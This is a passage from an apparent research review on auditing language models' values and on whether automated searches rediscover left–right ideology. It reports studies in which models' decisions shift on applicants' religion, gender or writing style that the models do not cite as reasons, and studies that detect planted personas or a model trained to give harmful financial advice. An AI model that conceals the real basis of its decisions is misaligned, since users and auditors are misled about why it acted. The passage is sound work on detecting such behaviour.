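Of the sampled conversations, 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so even a complete table would mainly show how one model's replies vary with the request. For instance, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A dimension that separates Claude from other models could barely vary across these conversations.

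Huang and colleagues compared their values with older lists and report that all of Schwartz's values, and all 36 in an earlier list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, seem to have an equivalent in their taxonomy. This is weak evidence of rediscovery, because it is easy to find an equivalent for almost anything among 3,307 labels. For example, they match Schwartz's "stimulation" with both intellectual curiosity and playfulness.

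A search can also recover every value on an existing list even if most of its findings are new. If each of Schwartz's ten values matched 20 of the 3,307 labels, the search would have recovered his whole list, but only 200 labels, or 6%, would be familiar. The critic's claim is about the share of findings that are already known. That share is probably well below 100% here, because Huang and colleagues found few epistemic or analytical values, such as logical coherence, in the human frameworks they examined.

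### Counting rediscoveries among applicants

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, come closest to counting rediscoveries directly, although their known categories are demographic rather than political. They searched for details of an application that change a model's decision but that the model doesn't give as a reason. They tested seven models on choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students.

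For each task, a language model read 30 applications and proposed details that might matter. It then rewrote applications in two versions, one emphasising a detail and the other reducing or removing it, and the tested model decided on both. A detail counted as a hidden bias if the decisions that changed favoured one version significantly more often than the other and the tested model cited the detail as a reason in at most 30% of those cases. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion.

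The published results have 26 rows: 13 for hiring, nine for loans and four for admissions. Of these, 23 are rediscoveries concerning gender, race, ethnicity or religion. The three new findings (12%) are Spanish ability in hiring, and English proficiency and a formal tone in loan applications.

However, the rows include many versions of the same bias. Gender has six rows in hiring alone, because some versions changed pronouns, others changed first names (from "Neil" to "Neila"), and others added a phrase such as "male Director". Arcuschin and colleagues kept them all because different versions may capture different aspects of a bias. That makes sense for an audit, but it means gender is counted six times and Spanish ability only once.

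| Counting rule | New | Total | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row | 3 | 26 | 12% |
| Every significant result for a single model | 6 | 51 | 12% |
| Versions merged within each task | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Versions merged across all tasks | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Merged across tasks, with Spanish ability treated as ethnicity | 2 | 5 | 40% |

The last rule is plausible because a follow-up test suggested that the preference for Spanish speakers was partly ethnic or cultural, and not just a preference for people who speak several languages. If so, one of the three discoveries is partly a known category.

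Merging the versions better shows how many kinds of bias the search found, but it leaves only six categories. If these were a random sample of the biases such a search could return, the 95% confidence interval for the share that is new would run from 12% to 88%. The list also changes from run to run. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on one model, they found a gender bias every time but an English proficiency bias only four times.

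The results exclude factors that the models openly discussed, such as geographic proximity and international experience, even though these also changed hiring decisions. Including such factors would raise the share of findings that are not demographic.

The count also depends on what the researchers regard as known. Arcuschin and colleagues call the three biases new because an earlier manual study of hiring had not covered them, but discrimination researchers had already studied how employers and lenders treat people who speak or write differently.

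The critic could go further and treat the known gender, race and religion biases as one left-wing preference for disadvantaged groups. Every significant gender effect favoured women, and every significant race effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the direction of these effects may partly reflect other details in the applications, such as women's names appearing with stereotypically female jobs. If the critic is right, however, merging the three biases leaves four findings, and three of those are new. Reducing the known biases to left–right would therefore increase the share of findings that left–right does not cover. The preferences for proficient English and formal writing would be especially hard to explain as part of that preference, since they probably disadvantage immigrants and people with less education.

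### What a left–right rate would depend on

A rediscovery rate for left–right would depend on similar choices and on the rule for what counts as a match. The correlations between Ye and colleagues' factors and Schwartz's values show how much that rule matters. If the cutoff is a correlation of 0.6, four of the five factors count as rediscoveries. If it is 0.7, only risk-taking does, and if it is 0.8, the rough threshold that Lawson and Robins give for "identical twins", none do.

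The number of findings also depends partly on a setting. When Movva and colleagues had their program learn 128 features instead of 32, it returned 72 distinct features in Community Alignment instead of 24. If none of the additional features were political, the political share would fall by two thirds without any change in the annotators' preferences. The search method matters too, since Inverse Constitutional AI, which the researchers ran on the same dataset for comparison, missed the dislike of sustainability.

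The closest figure in these studies to the share of features that reduce to left–right ideology is 16%, the five of 31 Community Alignment features whose effect differed with annotators' politics. This is a looser measure than reduction, because a small difference between political groups can be statistically significant in a large dataset. One of the five features is whether a response discusses food. Five features also differed between countries and four between levels of education, so politics was only one of several things that divided the annotators. To calculate a rate of reduction, researchers would have to estimate how much politics explains the disagreement over each feature, and how much disagreement remains among annotators who share the same politics.

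## Why a search may return the familiar or produce false novelty

A count of familiar and new dimensions is informative only if the search could have produced a different result. A search may return left–right ideology because the data contained little else, or because the model that named the results described them in political terms. It may also produce false novelty, where a known axis or noise is mistaken for a new dimension. These errors can arise from the responses, the mix of items, the hypotheses a model proposes or the names it gives them.

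### Responses that all share an assumption

Principal component analysis first subtracts the average of each column. If every model in an audit defers to doctors equally, the deference column becomes all zeros and cannot contribute to any component. The search would return only the ways the models differ, even if their shared deference affected users more than any of those differences.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found a shared leaning of this kind. The study surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four responses to each. For 70% of the requests, the responses varied along one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Two took opposite ends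 of the dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default response. The researchers scored a choice as 1 at the secular-rational or self-expression end, 0 at the traditional or survival end and 0.5 for the balanced response, then averaged each person's choices. They also had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced response.

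People's scores spread widely around the middle in all five countries. When answering in English, nearly all the models scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models. An auditor who searched the models' English answers could easily miss the traditional versus secular-rational axis and might wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with models' values.

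Some of the spread in the Americans' scores is probably noise. The main analysis left out every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time. If the requests were split evenly between the two dimensions, an American's score on each would be based on about three choices, and someone who chose at random would often land far from the middle. The models' scores averaged many more answers, so noise would scatter them less. But noise cannot explain why the models gathered in one corner rather than in the centre.

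When a model wrote four independent responses to a request, at least one leaned traditional in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one leaned towards survival values in 30%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably produce more varied values.

As a remedy, the researchers ask a single model to write the responses together and prompt it for "diverse values", a method they also used for Community Alignment. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt named neither.

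The researchers then tested whether training could recover a preference that was certainly present. For each request in PRISM, a GPT-4o judge picked the most traditional of four responses, or in a separate run the one closest to survival values. The researchers trained a small Llama model on those choices, and the judge compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the training had no effect on the value.

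| Source of the four responses | Win rate, traditional | Win rate, survival |
|---|---|---|
| One model, independent responses | 49% | 51% |
| 21 models, independent responses | 56% | 62% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% | 81% |

A judge that always applied a single value left almost no trace in the data from one model and only a faint one in the data from 21 models. A search for unknown values in such data would probably do no better.

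Asking a model for diversity can limit open-ended discovery, because the model decides what counts as diverse and may vary only familiar values. Asking for diversity also helps to reveal people's preferences rather than models' default behaviour. An auditor needs an outside comparison, such as people's choices or a model with different training, to find an assumption that all models share. Testing models in another language can also help. In Hindi, some of the 21 models moved towards traditional and survival values.

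The choice of topics can remove variation before anyone writes a response. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a model to draft Community Alignment's preset requests and told it to avoid subjects including politics and physical health. Annotators could still raise these subjects in their own requests, but the instruction may be one reason Movva and colleagues found so few political features in the dataset. It would also make the preset requests a poor place to look for deference to doctors.

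Models can share an assumption even when their positions differ. For *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) collected 156,000 responses to the political compass statements from six models, using 420 prompt variations. They found similar justifications across models and prompts, even where the stances differed. Two models might disagree about a tax while both appeal to what economists advise. An analysis of their stances alone would miss this shared deference to economists.

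### How the mix of items orders the components

Even when the data vary, the number of items on each subject affects which component comes first. Suppose a researcher has ten items about politics and three about trust in institutions, each scaled to a variance of 1. Any two political items correlate at 0.5 and any two trust items at 0.8, but political items are uncorrelated with trust items.

Statisticians call the variance of a principal component its eigenvalue. For a block of k items that all correlate at r, the largest eigenvalue is:

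- eigenvalue = 1 + (k − 1) × r

The 1 is an item's own variance, and each of the other k − 1 items adds r, its correlation with the first. The ten political items give 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the three trust items give 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. Dividing each result by the total variance of 13 gives that component's share.

| Items | Political component | Trust component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 political, 3 trust | 5.5 (42%) | 2.6 (20%) |
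| 8 political, 5 trust | 4.5 (35%) | 4.2 (32%) |
| 7 political, 6 trust | 4.0 (31%) | 5.0 (38%) |
| 3 political, 10 trust | 2.0 (15%) | 8.2 (63%) |

Respondents' views are the same in every row. With eight political items, replacing one with a trust item reverses the order of the dimensions. One researcher could report that left–right is the main dimension and another that institutional trust is, only because they wrote different questionnaires. As *Sequential Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2025) points out, the weights in a principal component analysis depend only on the items' statistical properties, and the researcher cannot build in a hypothesis about how the items relate.

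The same could be true of Buyl and colleagues' progressive-versus-nationalist component. If their 61 tags had included a dozen for scientists, doctors and other professionals, the same descriptions might have produced a different first component.

The method can also make familiar axes look new. With eight political and five trust items, the two eigenvalues differ by only 0.3. In a sample of 20 models, each would have a sampling error of about 1.4, so the program might well return two blends of politics and trust that don't look like known axes.

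Correlated axes cause a similar problem even with unlimited data, because principal components have to be uncorrelated. Suppose there are five political and five trust items, with correlations of 0.6 within each block and 0.3 between blocks. The first component is the sum of the two blocks, and the second is their difference. The average political score and the average trust score each explain only 28% of the variance in the second component. As with the rotated political compass, only a comparison with both axes together would show that the component is not new.

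If the researcher knows which items belong together, dividing each item by the square root of its block's largest eigenvalue gives every block the same weight. In the 13-item example, the two components would then tie, which is reasonable because the data contain no information about which subject matters more. If an open-ended search has no such blocks, the researcher can repeat the analysis on many random subsets of the items, keep the dimensions that recur, and use principal angles to compare them with the established axes as a set.

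### Differences that a model does not propose

Some searches have a language model read responses and propose how they differ, instead of using components, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with job and loan applications. Such a search can test only the differences the model proposes, and the model is unlikely to propose one that rarely appears in what it reads.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of model diffing, which means finding unexpected differences between two models. Both methods used the models' responses to 1,000 real user requests. In the first, a language model listed the differences within each pair of responses, and a program clustered the lists and summarised each cluster as a hypothesis. The second used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active more often in one model's responses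 than in the other's.

In one test, the researchers used a version of Google's Gemma that others had trained to assume the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both instead found that the model gave shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive answers, which was true but only a side effect of the training.

The researchers then checked whether there had been a difference to find. The trained model showed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 requests were likely to bring it out. When they sampled 200 responses to each of the 57 from both models, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable requests gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent. It counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in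 one response but not in a nearly identical one.

The miss was therefore mainly due to the requests. A search could miss a model's tendency to always side with the surveyor against the tenant in the same way, if few users ask about boundary disputes. Kempf and colleagues suggest writing requests aimed at the behaviour of interest. That works when an auditor already suspects a particular value, but an auditor with no suspicion can only cover as many subjects as possible.

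A rare difference is much easier to find when it is blatant. In another test, both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. One version of that hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of new requests, but in those cases the hypothesis identified the right model every time.

Models can also overlook things that are common in the text. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list the topics in four interviews about AI policy in India. The model entirely missed five of the 20 topics that policy experts later agreed on. Most of the five were rare, but civil society advocacy covered 16% of the interviews. The model's topics were also broader than the experts' and overlapped more, which would make it easy to miss a specific value within a familiar category.

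Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tested how much the choice of requests matters. They prompted a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without a persona. GPT-5 then proposed differences separately for each of 35 other subjects. The table shows the share of these subjects for which a proposed difference matched the persona.

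| Planted persona | Subjects that revealed it |
|---|---|
| Willing to defer to authorities | 69% |
| Politically liberal | 64% |
| Politically conservative | 61% |
| Willing to defer to experts | 50% |
| Against immigration | 38% |
| Against LGBTQ rights | 10% |

At least one subject revealed the persona in every run. Deference to experts was somewhat harder to find than a general political leaning, so a search that covered only a few subjects might find only the political leaning. The figure for opposition to LGBTQ rights is probably low because the model tended to resist adopting that persona. The personas were also set by explicit instructions, and differences that arise in ordinary training may be subtler.

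Pope and colleagues also tried to stop GPT-5, which proposed the hypotheses, from repeating itself. Once enough hypotheses had passed an initial test, the program summarised their themes and told the model to look for something else. In one comparison, a measure of how much the hypotheses differed in wording rose only slightly, from 0.874 to 0.898, while the number that passed the final test fell from 124 to 117. Without the instruction, the model more often returned to the differences that were easiest to detect.

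### One difference under many names

The jangle fallacy is giving one difference several names, and an automated search can produce this error. Pope and colleagues planted a single persona each time, yet an average of 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed their test. About 12 of these did not match the persona and usually described related but less specific traits. An auditor who counted every hypothesis that passed as a discovery would report nearly 35 differences, although the researchers had introduced only one.

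Pope and colleagues' test is still stricter than many. GPT-5 proposes each hypothesis from one set of requests, and a different model tests it on others. The testing model is given the hypothesis and one response, but not the name of the model that wrote it, and rates how well the response matches the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is useful, these ratings separate the responses of the two models being compared better than chance. Because the search tests many hypotheses, Pope and colleagues also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

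The procedure guards against noise. In a comparison of a Llama model with a version trained to forget the Harry Potter books, none of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed in any of three runs. When the prompts instead asked the models to complete factual sentences, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer or less accurate completions.

The number of discoveries depends on the testing model. For a Llama model in which the researchers had edited ten facts, an average of 29 hypotheses passed with one testing model, 17 with another and 14 with a third. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with several testing models.

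To merge duplicates, Pope and colleagues have the testing model rate a shared set of responses against every validated hypothesis, then group the hypotheses whose ratings rise and fall together. This catches duplicates better than comparing their wording. For example, it would probably group "respects professional judgment" with "distrusts amateur advice", though the two share few words. But the number of groups does not show how many distinct dimensions there are, because the program must return between three and eight. It would split even 35 descriptions of a single planted persona into at least three groups.

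### Names that sound familiar

A labelling model may also describe an unfamiliar cluster in familiar political terms. How often this happens is uncertain, but there is good evidence that a label influences the people who check it.

In the study of Indian AI policy, two experts who saw GPT-4's list of topics before making their own mostly merged or removed its topics and finished with 12, while two who did not see the list finished with 27. The experts then assigned topics to passages from new interviews. They agreed with 71% of the model's assignments when they saw its suggestions first, and with 44% when they did not. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions. Four experts are too few for precise estimates, but *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports similar anchoring among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task.

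If a model labels the audit's cluster "progressive values", an expert who approves that label has not independently confirmed it. The expert should name the cluster from its examples before seeing the model's label.

Party names can influence labels too. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found that human coders were more likely to rate a statement as positive when it carried the name of Austria's Greens, and as negative when it carried the name of the far-right FPÖ. The names of two centrist parties had no effect. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) adapts the experiment to language models by showing them each of 200 statements once with each of four party names and once with none. An auditor could similarly label every cluster with and without the names of parties and politicians. If the label "left-wing" appears only when the names are included, the names probably produced it.

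Labels can be fairly stable when the clusters are fixed. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) compared how labels from three language models sorted the same clusters into types of situation. The second and third models' groupings scored 0.86 and 0.81 for agreement with the first model's, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Results are less stable when a language model creates the clusters as it goes. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), GPT-4.1 gave each of 250 samples either an existing label or a new one, and the clusters changed with the order of the data. In one dataset, it put everything under "Online Shopping and Purchase". If an audit began with a few answers about elections, the model could similarly put later answers under a broad political label. Shuffling the data and repeating the search would reveal this.

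*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) found that a fixed set of categories made a model's analysis of customer feedback more repeatable, but warns that repeatable results can preserve a systematic error. Similarly, sorting every cluster into "left", "right" or "neither" would probably give repeatable results but would never reveal a new dimension.

Held-out data cannot show which of two names for a dimension is correct if both fit the same responses. To tell "defers to experts" from "leans left", the auditor needs new questions where expert advice favors the right-leaning answer, such as questions about rent control, to which economists have objected.
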